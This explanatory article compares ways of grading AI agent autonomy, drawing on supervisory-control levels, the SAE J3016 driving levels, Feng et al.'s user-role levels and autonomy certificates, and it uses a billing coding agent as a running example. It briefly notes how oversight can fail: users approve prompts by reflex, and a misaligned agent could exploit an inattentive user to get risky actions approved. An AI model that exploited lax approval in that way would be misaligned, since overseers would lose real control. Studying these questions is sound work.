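# Classifying the autonomy of AI agents: by the human's role or by what the agent can do

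## Two ways to say how autonomous an agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages. Its autonomy is the extent to which it operates without human involvement. Companies that deploy agents, regulators who write rules for them and researchers who test them all need to grade that autonomy. There are two common ways to do this, and the same agent can rank high on one and low on the other. The first grades an agent by what people still have to do, which may be giving every instruction, approving certain actions, or only reading the result. This method comes from supervisory control, the engineering study of how people direct automated machines. The second grades an agent by how much it could accomplish alone, and is used in AI benchmarks and in AI companies' safety thresholds.

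### The billing agent

Suppose a company's billing software starts charging some customers twice. An engineer gives the problem to a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and changes software. The agent reads the logs, edits the code, runs the tests, and can deploy the fix to the live system that charges customers.

In one setting, the engineer approves every command. The agent proposes opening a log file, then changing the code, and continues this way until the last of about forty approvals puts the fix on the live system. In the other setting, the engineer types a request at six in the evening and goes home. By morning, the agent has written a report explaining that a retry routine had repeated a charge whenever the bank was slow to answer, and that the corrected code passed its tests and has been running on the live system since midnight.

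The model, tools and passwords are the same in both settings, and so is the agent's capability, meaning what it can accomplish regardless of what anyone permits it to do. Only the engineer's role has changed. The agent therefore gets the same grade in both settings if it is graded by capability, but two very different grades if it is graded by the human's role.

Commercial coding agents already work like this. Anthropic offers the choice as a setting in its coding agent, Claude Code, and users can change it mid-session. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the actions in the user's place. New sessions on Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions have started in auto mode since 14 August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users had already been moving away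 from manual approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval roughly 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Manual approval was the default at the time, so these figures are a poor guide to how often people do this now.

The case also runs the other way. The same company has a small script that checks every ten minutes whether the billing server is responding and restarts it if it isn't. An engineer wrote it years ago and nobody has looked at it for months. The script could never have found the double charge. Measured by human involvement, though, it is more autonomous than the coding agent in either setting, since the agent at least had someone to read its report in the morning. (A plain script contains no AI and is strictly speaking no AI agent.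 Put a small language model in its place, with one tool for restarting the server, and the comparison comes out the same.)

Real traffic contains similar pairs. For its study of agents in use, Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers who build on its models, and had its model Claude score each one from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Calls that deployed bug fixes to live web applications averaged 4.8 for autonomy, while calls that ran routine "heartbeat" checks, which confirm that a system is still up, averaged 8.0. The more demanding job had the lower autonomy score. It also had the higher risk score, 3.6 against 1.1, which may be why people supervise it more closely. Claude had no fixed criteria for each score, and Anthropic treats the scores as useful for little beyond comparing actions with each other.

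### Agent, agency and autonomy

"Agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement to the 1970s and find that the leading AI companies still disagree. They quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic that emphasizes a language model's control over its own process and its use of tools. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* describes AI agents as systems with some autonomy that sense their surroundings, act on them and use tools when a goal requires it.

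Some of these definitions require autonomy, which makes it awkward to grade how autonomous an agent is. If an agent must work independently, the billing agent hardly counts as one while the engineer is approving each command, but becomes one when the engineer leaves. Anthropic avoided this problem in its measurements by counting any AI system with tools that let it take actions as an agent, then finding out how independent it was.

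Definitions of autonomy also vary. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from robotics, where autonomy broadly means operating for a long period without a human operator. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. The word "designed" is deliberate, because the paper argues that a developer can choose the level of autonomy for a given set of capabilities and a given environment. Anthropic puts less weight on the developer and treats autonomy as a property of a deployment, which emerges from the model's behaviour, how the user oversees it and the design of the product. Anthropic's definition fits the billing agent better, because the engineer changed the agent's autonomy without changing its design. The paper's definition has a practical advantage, which is that an outside body can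 inspect a design before anyone uses the product.

The restart script shows another ambiguity in the word "autonomy". Anthropic describes a highly autonomous agent as one that makes its own decisions about what to do and how, with little or no human involvement. This description combines discretion with the absence of people, which usually go together in a capable agent but not in a simple one. The restart script has no discretion, yet it has run unattended for months. If autonomy means operating without human involvement, the script is highly autonomous. Readers who disagree are probably taking autonomy to mean discretion.

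Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which many writers treat as the same thing. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention to act and carry it out. An agent with few tools has little agency because it can do little. Their example is an agent that can call a calculator but can't browse the web. If it runs all day in the background of an application, doing large volumes of calculations without supervision, it has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback before continuing has more agency and less autonomy than the calculator agent.

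The company can therefore change the billing agent's agency and autonomy separately. If it takes away the password for the live system, the agent still works through the night without asking anyone anything, but it can at most leave a corrected file for the engineer to deploy. This lowers its agency but not its autonomy. If the company instead gives the agent the customer database and an email account, but requires approval for every use of them, its agency rises and its autonomy falls. Neither change affects how well the underlying model finds faults, but the tools do affect what the agent as a whole can get done, so agency and capability partly overlap.

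OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls for its coding agent, Codex. The sandbox mode limits what Codex can technically do, such as where it can write files and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. Users can combine the two freely. One listed combination lets Codex only read files and never ask for approval, which makes it close to the calculator agent. The vocabulary is still unsettled, though. OpenAI says that users can turn off approval prompts under any sandbox mode and still control the agent's "level of autonomy" through the constraints they set. In Feng, McDonald and Zhang's terms, those constraints govern agency.

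*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of how people assign causes when AI is involved, treats autonomy as continuous and multidimensional. It knowingly uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, because autonomy was the only component of agency that its experiments varied, so more of one always meant more of the other. This is harmless in an experiment that holds tools and goals fixed, but a company that sets tools and approvals separately can't assume that agency and autonomy rise together.

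### The human's side

Role allocation is the division of planning, deciding, acting, monitoring and taking over between human and machine. While the engineer approves each command, the agent plans and acts, and the engineer decides and monitors. Overnight, the agent plans, decides, acts and monitors. People easily forget about taking over. If the new code starts triple-charging customers at two in the morning, nobody has the job of stepping in. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, observe that the levels in older scales of automation differ mostly in sequence (whether the machine makes its suggestion before or after the human's contribution) and initiative (whether it acts unless someone halts it or waits for a positive instruction).

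Supervisory control is one way to divide work between a person and a machine. The person instructs and monitors the machine, which carries out the detailed control itself. The engineer Thomas Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, compared it to a supervisor directing and monitoring a human subordinate. Part of its early appeal was that it helped with delays in controlling distant machines. An operator steering a remote arm in space sees each movement only after a delay, but can largely avoid this problem by sending goals and letting a computer at the far end manage the movements. In Sheridan's 1992 definition, quoted in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019), the human programs the computer intermittently and receives information from it continually, while the computer closes the control loop itself. This means the computer senses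 the state of the process, acts on it and senses again, with no person in between.

*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the five stages of Sheridan's framework fit coding agents. In that framework, the supervisor plans, teaches the machine by turning the plan into instructions, monitors it, intervenes when something needs correcting, and learns from the result. An engineer who tells the billing agent to leave the tax code alone, watches its progress and stops it when it strays is doing what Sheridan described. But Sheridan was mostly describing machines that carried out the goals or instructions people gave them, while a coding agent works out much of its own method. After observing 19 experienced developers at work, Park and colleagues identified seven stages, including waiting, reviewing the output, fixing things by hand and updating reusable material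 such as standing instructions. In the overnight setting, the engineer's work is nearly all planning and review.

Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, monitor, correct and stop a system. Someone can have the assignment without the ability, so a setting with a lot of human involvement may provide little oversight. Wilson and colleagues criticize the phrase "human in the loop", which companies and governments use to reassure people that a person takes part in an automated decision. They ask who that person is, what the person can see, when the person can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect. The engineer with forty approvals to give clearly has the assignment, but may give the thirty-eighth without understanding what it allows. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of the prompts probably concern safe commands,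 but the company takes a rate that high as a sign that many people click through by reflex.

### What the grades are for

A scheme for grading autonomy has to be useful for three purposes, and one that works well for one purpose may fail for another.

One is evaluation, because somebody has to be able to test an agent to find out which grade to give it. Most current tests are capability benchmarks, which measure how often an agent succeeds at a set of tasks. Feng and colleagues argue that testers cannot determine an agent's autonomy from these scores alone, since a developer can change its autonomy without changing its capability. The billing agent would get the same benchmark score whether or not the engineer stayed at the desk.

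Regulators and employers also use grades to set rules for how closely people must supervise an agent, and over which actions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises organisations to assess the risk of an agent's actions before deploying it, and lists the scope of those actions, their reversibility and the agent's level of autonomy as separate factors. The restart script shows why a rule-maker would want to keep them separate. It is very autonomous, but the worst it can do is restart a server at a bad moment.

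The human's role also seems relevant to who is liable when an agent causes harm. If the billing agent's fix refunds the wrong customers, the loss could fall on the engineer who approved it, the company that deployed the agent or the firm that built it. But the human's role is easy to overstate. Wilson and colleagues point out that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the EU later withdrew, excluded systems in which a human played a role. That gave companies a reason to claim a human in the loop without being more specific.

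Four positions compete to supply the grades:

- **Role-based levels** grade an agent by what the human still does. Feng and colleagues use five user roles, from operator to observer, in a line of scales that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for undersea robots, of 1978.
- **Capability-based levels** grade it by the tasks it can complete or how well it performs them, for example by its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate.
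- **Two separate scales**, as Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, propose, record what an agent can do on one and what its organisation allows it to do on the other.
- **No levels at all** is the view that people and agents share work in too many different ways for any ladder to capture, and that a description of the particular arrangement should replace the grade.

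## Levels of automation from undersea robots to cars

Engineers at first assigned each task entirely to a person or a machine. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what each does better, and designers used such lists to make permanent assignments. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) describes this static allocation as a major part of research on people and machines just after the Second World War. Static allocation had no category for a job that a person and a computer do together.

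By the 1970s, undersea work was becoming a job of that kind. Commercial divers were dying in the North Sea at an alarming rate, and deeper work would exceed what a human body can safely stand. One alternative was a teleoperator, an unmanned vehicle with cameras and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. But operators saw little in murky water, and the arms were slow and clumsy compared with human hands. A fully independent robot wasn't possible either, because no one knew how to build one that could handle a new task each time without help. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined the options between these two, in which a computer manages parts of the job while a person supervises.

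A manipulator system from the same MIT laboratory shows how this worked. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided the arm onto the nut, recorded that position and entered a short routine by pressing buttons. The computer then gripped the nut, turned it half a circle and pulled. If the pull met resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm went back and turned it again. The operator could take over at any time by pulling on the control stick.

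### Ten levels for one decision

Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels for describing such arrangements. Each level covers a single step in a job, at which either the human or the computer has to settle on an action and start it. In paraphrase, the levels are:

| Level | The human | The computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works out the options, picks one and gives the order | Carries out the order |
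| 2 | Picks an option and gives the order | Lists the options |
| 3 | Picks an option, not necessarily the suggested one, and gives the order | Lists the options and suggests one |
| 4 | Decides whether to go ahead with the computer's choice | Picks an action |
| 5 | Approves or refuses | Picks an action and starts it if the human approves |
| 6 | Can stop the action before it starts | Picks an action, gives notice, and starts it unless the human objects in time |
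| 7 | Receives a report afterwards | Does the whole job and always reports |
| 8 | Has to ask for a report | Does the whole job and reports only if asked |
| 9 | May or may not hear about it | Does the whole job and decides whether to report |
| 10 | May or may not hear about it | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report |

Most people know the scale from later copies that give each level a single line, such as the list in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The original table also had one column for the human's functions and another for the computer's, with arrows joining them. These functions were small acts such as requesting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the other party. At level 5, for example, the computer selects an action, and the human must approve it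 before the computer starts it. The two columns make it easier to see that the human and the computer depend on each other at most levels, whereas the one-line copies make the levels look like steps towards an independent machine. People who want to drop levels altogether think this mutual dependence is a large part of what the copies lost.

The scale fits the billing agent easily. When the engineer approves each of its roughly forty commands, the agent is at level 5. Overnight it is at level 7, because it deploys the fix itself and leaves a report in the morning. The script that restarts the billing server is at level 8, because people find out what it did only if they open its log. It is arguably at level 10, since it also determines whether a restart is necessary. Either way, the script ranks above the coding agent, because the scale measures only what is left for a person to do.

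Because each level covers one step, an agent can be at several levels during one job. The company might let the billing agent edit files freely and report afterwards, but require approval before it deploys anything. Its edits would be at level 7 and its deployments at level 5, so calling it "a level 5 agent" would hide most of what it does unsupervised.

Level 6 changes what happens when the human doesn't respond. Suppose the billing agent has its corrected code ready at 11:30 p.m. and messages the engineer, who is at home. At level 5, it asks for permission to deploy and waits. If the engineer is asleep, customers keep paying twice until morning. At level 6, the agent gives notice that it will deploy at midnight, and the engineer can stop it before then. If the engineer doesn't object, the agent deploys, whether the engineer studied the change and liked it or never saw the message.

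An inattentive engineer therefore causes delay at level 5 and lets mistakes through at level 6. Which is worse depends on the job. Here, double charges accumulate while the fix waits, which is a reason to prefer level 6. If the fix also sent out refunds, which are hard to get back from customers, level 5 would look better.

The value of the veto also depends on how long it lasts, which the number 6 doesn't show. The engineer has half an hour to receive the message, understand the change and reach a computer, but an agent that allowed only three seconds would also be level 6. In the 1978 wording of level 6, the computer informs the human in plenty of time to stop the action, while in the list that Parasuraman and colleagues printed in 2000, the human has only a restricted time to veto it.

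### A separate level for each stage

The ten levels mostly cover choosing an action and carrying it out, with little on earlier work such as finding out what is wrong. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided a system's work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so describing a system takes four levels, one for each stage.

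For the billing agent, acquiring information means opening the logs. Analysis is the step from those logs to the conclusion that a retry routine repeats a charge when the bank is slow. The decision is which remedy to use, since the company could also switch retries off entirely. Acting covers editing the code, testing it and deploying it. A rough profile for the two settings would be:

| Stage | Engineer approves every command | Agent works overnight |
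|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Medium: the agent proposes which logs to open and the engineer approves | High: the agent opens what it needs |
| Analysing it | High: the agent works out the cause | High: the same |
| Deciding | Medium: the agent picks a remedy and the engineer approves (level 5) | High: the agent picks a remedy and reports later (level 7) |
| Acting | High: the agent makes the change once it has approval | High: the same |

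When the engineer goes home, only two of the four stages change. Acting doesn't change, because the agent already did all the typing during the day. Analysis doesn't change either, which is more worrying. During the day, the engineer has to approve commands but not the conclusion that a slow bank explains the double charges, even though every later command depends on it. The engineer can check that conclusion by reading the logs, but doesn't have to.

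If the company takes away the agent's password for the live system, the levels for acting and for deciding to deploy drop, while those for the first two stages stay high. A single number in place of the profile would show a drop but not which stages it came from.

Parasuraman and colleagues intended the model for designers choosing what to automate and how far. They start from the premise that automation takes over some of a person's work but also changes the work that remains, and may add new work in coordinating with the machine. Their primary criterion is therefore how a given level of automation affects human performance. This includes the person's mental workload and grasp of what is going on, and whether the person comes to trust the machine too much or loses the skill to do the job without it. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences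 of a wrong decision or action would be.

These criteria can sometimes favour a higher level. Giving forty approvals in a row is a lot of work for the engineer and may not add much understanding, so a design with three approvals at important points could do better on the primary criterion. The secondary criteria help decide where those approvals should go. Opening the wrong log does almost no harm, so the agent can do that alone. Deploying to the live system can wrongly charge thousands of customers, so a cautious designer would keep that decision at level 5 until the agent has a good record.

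Endsley and Kaber had published another scale the year before, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They too rejected the choice between giving a task to the human and giving it to the machine. Their ten levels divide four functions (monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it) between human and computer in different ways. The middle levels were meant to keep operators involved, so that they would still know what was happening if they had to step in. Whether people stay alert in such roles is an empirical question, and less automation does not always help.

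In his part of the article by Hancock and colleagues, Wickens later recombined levels and stages into a degree of automation, which rises when the machine has more authority and when the automation applies to later stages. On this view, a system that acts by itself is more automated than one that only gathers information by itself. This roughly orders profiles that would otherwise be hard to compare, but a designer can't use it to weigh a high level at an early stage against a middling level at a late one.

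The level of automation can also change during a job. Much of the research that Hancock and colleagues review concerns adaptive automation, in which human and machine exchange tasks as they work, for example when the human is overloaded. One system let Apache helicopter pilots negotiate with the automation over who would do which flight tasks. Claude Code users make a simpler change when they switch its approval mode mid-session. In both cases, a single level describes the arrangement only at a particular moment, so the product as a whole would have to be given a range of levels.

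### Driving as a table of duties

The best-known role-based levels are the six for cars in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard usually known as J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued it in January 2014. SAE largely adopted levels from a report by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute on the legal consequences of vehicle automation, and added a sixth for full automation.

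The standard starts from a list of what driving involves. It covers everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic, but leaves out decisions about where and when to travel, which it treats as the user's business. The level then depends on who has each duty while the automation is on:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operational design domain |
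|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system (the system does one of the two) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | User, who becomes the driver | Limited |
| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
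| 5: full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At level 1, the system might keep a safe distance from the car in front while the driver steers. At level 2 it does both, but the driver still has to watch the road and correct the system. From level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is on. Automatic emergency braking and ordinary cruise control don't count towards these levels. Emergency braking acts only for a moment and leaves the driver with the same job as before, and ordinary cruise control holds a speed without responding to traffic.

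The levels apply to features, and one car may have several. It could have level 2 assistance on the highway, a level 3 feature for traffic jams and a level 4 feature that parks the car by itself, all using much of the same hardware and software. The car's level is that of whichever feature is on. The billing agent similarly has one set of components and more than one division of work.

Fallback is the duty to take over, or to bring the system to a safe state, when the automation reaches its limits. SAE International separates it from driving because a system may be able to drive without being able to cope when something goes wrong. If a level 3 car driving itself through a traffic jam reaches a crash it can't get around, it alerts the person in the driver's seat, who takes the wheel and steers past. If a level 4 car in a city centre suffers a failure, it turns on its hazard lights, parks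 at the side of the road and calls for help, and nobody on board has to do anything.

Nobody had this duty during the billing agent's night shift. The company could assign it to an on-call engineer, whom the agent wakes when something looks wrong, which resembles level 3. Or it could build the agent to notice new billing errors and restore the old code by itself, which resembles level 4. The agent does the same work in either arrangement, so a grade based only on that work would not distinguish them.

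The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. It can include the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the speed. One example in the standard is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. SAE International acknowledges that these conditions are separate from the division of roles, and that its levels combine the two for simplicity. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in their domain. For levels 1 to 4, an accurate description has to give the domain as well as the level.

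A level can be very misleading about how capable a machine is if the domain isn't given. Airport shuttles have operated at level 4 for decades, on fixed routes with barriers that keep everything else out. A level 3 feature that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, needs far better technology. Like the restart script, the shuttle needs no human because its job is so simple. SAE International therefore treats its numbers as names for different arrangements, not as a ranking of the technology.

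The standard also avoids the word "autonomous". Researchers in robotics and AI had long used it for systems with the ability and authority to make their own decisions, but people came to use it for automation in general. SAE International adds that even the most advanced driving systems obey their users' commands and so are not self-governing. The word causes the same confusion with AI agents, between having discretion and operating without people.

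### The maker's intention

A level in J3016 describes what the manufacturer designed a feature to do, and is not a measurement. A section heading in the standard states this, and the section explains that no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it knows from design, development and testing, and tells users what to expect.

Poor performance therefore doesn't automatically change a level. A feature designed for level 5 stays at level 5 if it encounters a road it can't handle. A level 4 prototype stays at level 4 while a test driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene. People also keep their roles when they neglect them. In an example from SAE International, a driver who stops watching the road while a level 1 system is on is still the driver. Someone who falls asleep in a level 3 car is still responsible for fallback.

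Outsiders have had to rely on the maker too. A research consortium, the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, developed a method for sorting features into the levels. Its *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* notes that correct sorting requires the manufacturer's own description of how to use the feature properly. The US Department of Transportation made manufacturers responsible for determining the level when it adopted the SAE definitions in its guidance of September 2016, as Mobility Engineering reported in *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. The federal road safety agency would review each designation and advise the manufacturer if it disagreed. (British law has since taken another route, in which the government decides whether a vehicle counts as self-driving.)

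This is a reasonable way to assign duties, since drivers need to be told what to do before the journey begins. But it makes the level weak evidence of how the car will behave, because the level stays the same even if the manufacturer is wrong about its own product.

### What level 3 requires of the car

At levels 1 and 2, the driver watches the road and can notice the system's mistakes. At level 3, the driver may stop watching and only has to be receptive, which means able to respond to an alert. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people notice when it rings even if they weren't monitoring it. The arrangement depends on the alert, because a driver who isn't watching may not notice a problem without one.

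At level 3, the car must therefore detect when it is about to leave its operational design domain or has a failure that stops it driving reliably, and then request that the person take over. Under the standard, it should keep driving for at least several seconds after the request, so that the person has time to look up and understand the situation.

Recognizing a limit can be difficult. One example in the standard is a highway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. If the lines disappear for a short stretch, the car can use a digital map or follow the vehicle ahead without involving the driver. If they disappear for longer, the driver has to take over. Alerting the driver at every worn patch of paint would make the feature hardly worth having, but alerting too late would leave someone who wasn't watching the road to handle an emergency.

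So a level defined by the human's role also presupposes a capability. At level 3, the person can safely look away only if the car reliably recognizes its limits. There are a few exceptions, such as a burst tyre, which the person is expected to feel and respond to without an alert.

AI agents raise the same difficulty whenever someone tells them to ask if they are unsure. The engineer might let the billing agent work through the evening on condition that it calls about anything unusual. This is cautious only if the agent can tell what is unusual. If it confidently misreads the logs, it won't call, and the engineer will assume nothing is wrong. Approving every command at least gives the engineer a chance to notice the error without relying on the agent to report it.

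### The case for grading roles

The best argument for this tradition is that it makes clear what people have to do. SAE International lists clarifying the driver's role first among the purposes of its levels. The owner of a new car needs to know whether they can read or sleep on the way to work. The car's mistake rate can't settle that, because even a very good system may need a driver to take over. At level 2 the driver has to watch the road. At level 3 the driver may read but has to stay awake, and at level 4 the driver may also sleep.

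Designers also get requirements from these grades that they couldn't get from knowing only how well the car can drive. A level 3 car needs an alert that will get a person's attention and a way to hand over control with enough time to spare. A level 4 car has to be able to reach safety by itself, so its maker might install a second computer or a backup power supply. Up to level 3, the system has to give up control immediately when the person asks for it, but at levels 4 and 5 it may delay, for example until the car has come out of a tight bend.

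Role-based levels also stay useful as technology changes. J3016 doesn't define its levels by the type of sensor or software, so carmakers can replace both without making the definitions obsolete. Sheridan and Verplank wrote about undersea mechanical arms decades before anyone supervised a language model, but their level 5 still accurately describes an engineer approving a coding agent's commands. Grades based on what machines can do need updating more often, because a task that only the best systems can complete one year may be routine the next. After such changes, it still makes sense to ask who takes over when a system fails, even if the answer is different.

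Basing the grade on the intended role also has an advantage, even though it leaves less evidence to support the grade. If levels recorded what people actually did, a driver who neglected to watch the road in a level 2 car would raise its grade to something like level 3, even though the car had gained no ability to recognize its limits. Under J3016 the car stays at level 2, the driver is still supposed to be watching, and after a crash an investigator can compare what the driver did with what the role required.

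## Grading AI agents by the role left to the user

Under J3016, a carmaker decides which duties a feature will leave to the driver. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang take a similar approach to software agents. A carmaker can't turn a level 2 feature into a level 4 one by changing a setting, but they argue that the developer of an AI agent can do something close to that. With the same model, tools and environment, the agent can work at any of five levels, so its autonomy is a design decision and doesn't simply follow from the model's capability. If they are right, companies and regulators don't have to accept whatever autonomy a new model makes possible.

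### Five roles for the user

Each level takes its name from the user's role. The user is whoever makes the initial request, usually a person, though it can be another AI agent.

| Level and user's role | Who plans | Can the user take over the work? | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: operator | User | The user runs the work throughout | Management of the plan; the agent acts only when called on or after approval |
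| 2: collaborator | User and agent together | Yes, at any point | Transfer of control in both directions; a shared view of progress |
| 3: consultant | Agent, with the user's advice | Perhaps not directly, but the user can pause the agent and request changes | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
| 4: approver | Agent | Not specified; the user steps in when the agent asks | Approval of consequential actions; a say in which actions need it |
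| 5: observer | Agent | No | An emergency off switch |

(The names can mislead. Lassiter and Bent set these levels beside an older scale that names the AI's role, in which the consultant is the AI and ranks below the collaborator. Here the consultant is the user and ranks above.)

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one agent and one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The billing agent illustrates them equally well. At every level it has the same model, the same access to the logs, code and live system, and the same request to stop the double charges.

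At level 1, the engineer runs the investigation and the agent helps when asked. The engineer starts with the logs from the day the complaints began, asks the agent to find the duplicate charges, then opens the payment code and asks what the retry routine does. The agent may suggest a correction but doesn't make it until the engineer accepts. Feng and colleagues consider this level suitable for high-stakes expert work and for people who want to learn a skill as they go. They don't specify how much planning the agent may do, since even a request like "fix this function" requires some. The agent also has to recognize decisions that depend on the user's preferences, such as whether to refund customers at once or wait until they complain, and leave them to the engineer.

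A level 2 agent drafts a plan, and the engineer edits it. The engineer might keep the call to the bank and give the agent the log search, so that both work at once and can see each other's progress. If the agent keeps rerunning the same failing test, the engineer can take over, finish the step and hand control back. People need time to learn which jobs to give an agent. Feng and colleagues leave open how to shorten that learning time and how an agent should respond when someone takes over halfway through an edit.

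At level 3, the agent plans the repair, does most of the work, and consults the engineer about things the engineer is likely to know, such as whether the bank sometimes confirms a payment hours late. The engineer can ask for changes but may be unable to edit the agent's code directly. The answer about the bank is much more useful before the agent chooses a remedy than afterwards. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can tell when to ask, and what it should do if a late answer invalidates several finished steps. People do seem to object when they get the chance. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

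At level 4, the agent asks only when it can't or mustn't continue alone. Before going home, the engineer tells it to get approval for any deployment. It chooses a remedy without advice, tests it, and messages the engineer when the fix is ready or when it needs a password. A level 3 agent would have asked what kind of fix the engineer wanted, whereas this one presents its own choice for a yes or no. Feng and colleagues warn that approval may become a formality, and that the agent has to recognize by itself any consequential actions that nobody listed in advance. They also worry that a misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with its user's, could take advantage of an inattentive user to get risky actions approved.

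The level 5 agent also deploys the fix. The engineer can read its activity log and shut it down, but can't correct it. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see a better case for using them in closed environments, where mistakes can't reach the outside world, and for work so complex that human intervention makes the result worse. A live billing system is not a closed environment. Feng and colleagues leave open what monitoring would tell a person when to use the off switch. They also leave open what should happen afterwards, which is a serious gap if the engineer stops the agent when half the servers have the new code.

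When the engineer goes home and finds the fix live in the morning, the agent was strictly below level 5 if the engineer could have messaged it overnight and changed its course, even if nobody did. Otherwise, it seems to have been at level 5. The daytime setting is harder to place. The engineer approves every command, which is a level 1 control, but the agent works out the cause and plans the repair, as it would at level 3 or 4. Feng and colleagues would call this low autonomy, since the agent has to consult its user before each action. But an engineer using a coding agent can hand over the planning and still control every action, while their levels assume that people give up planning and permission more or less together.

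### The case for treating autonomy as a choice

The best reason to grade agents by the user's role is that people can choose that role. A company that buys access to a model has little control over how capable the model is, but it can require an engineer's approval before anything reaches the live billing system. As with cars, the chosen level also determines which controls the agent needs, such as a way to pass work back and forth at level 2 or a list of actions that need approval at level 4.

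Better models don't make the lower levels obsolete either. A more capable billing agent is also a better collaborator, because it can explain the retry routine more clearly and catch an engineer's edit that would break something. A junior engineer who needs to understand the payment system may also learn more by sharing the repair than by reading about it the next morning. Feng and colleagues treat a level 2 product as serving a different purpose from a level 5 product, whereas a scale that treats independence as the goal would make it look unfinished.

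### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng and colleagues propose that developers could prove their choice of autonomy level to others with an autonomy certificate, a digital document giving the highest level at which an agent may operate with its model, prompts, tools and environment. A third party would issue the certificate, such as the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit evaluator METR or a private company. Other developers and other agents could read it before working with the agent.

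To get an autonomy certificate, the developer gives the issuer a working copy of the agent and an autonomy case, which argues that the agent will behave at a particular level and no higher. It resembles a safety case, which argues that a system is safe in stated conditions. The autonomy case sets out objectives, reasons to believe the agent meets them, evidence for those reasons and the conditions in which they apply. The issuer then runs private tests. If the agent fails them, the developer has to revise the agent or the case.

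If the billing agent's developer wants a level 4 certificate, one objective would be that the agent never deploys without approval. The evidence might be logs from trial runs and proof that the deployment tool rejects any request without an engineer's sign-off. The issuer could try to get the agent to deploy without approval by telling it that the engineer is unreachable and customers are losing money every minute.

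The certificate covers only the agent the issuer tested. If the company later gives the billing agent a tool for editing the customer database, the agent will face new situations where it should ask, and the certificate may no longer be valid. A new environment can have the same effect. The developer then has to renew the certificate, though Feng and colleagues would allow a faster review for minor changes.

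That could still mean many renewals. In July 2026, an outside firm compared coding agents for Anthropic, including the mode of OpenAI's Codex in which an automated reviewer checks the agent's actions. When Anthropic published the results on 7 August, it noted that OpenAI had released a new version of the reviewer the week before, which could change the results. Certificates for products like these might expire within weeks.

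Under *Soei* (2026), a proposal for overseeing coding agents, an agent earns a level for a class of tasks by meeting set standards of evidence. It loses that level automatically if results from repeated tests or live use get worse, for example after a model upgrade. The billing agent would keep its level through a harmless upgrade, whereas Feng and colleagues would have the developer apply for renewal first. *Soei* saves work, but people may discover a bad upgrade only after the upgraded agent has dealt with real customers. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) focuses on testing before release and requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level, which is sensible because fewer people will be there to catch mistakes.

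Feng and colleagues also use certificates to criticize AI companies' safety frameworks, some of which set thresholds such as whether an agent can earn its own revenue. A level 5 agent that earns money alone would cross that threshold, but a level 4 agent that needs one approval would not, even though the risks are similar if any user can give that approval with a click. This criticism of pass-or-fail thresholds is fair, but it also applies to their own scale. If one click separates level 4 from level 5, a level 4 certificate offers little protection unless the person clicking has good reason to refuse sometimes.

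### The levels in use

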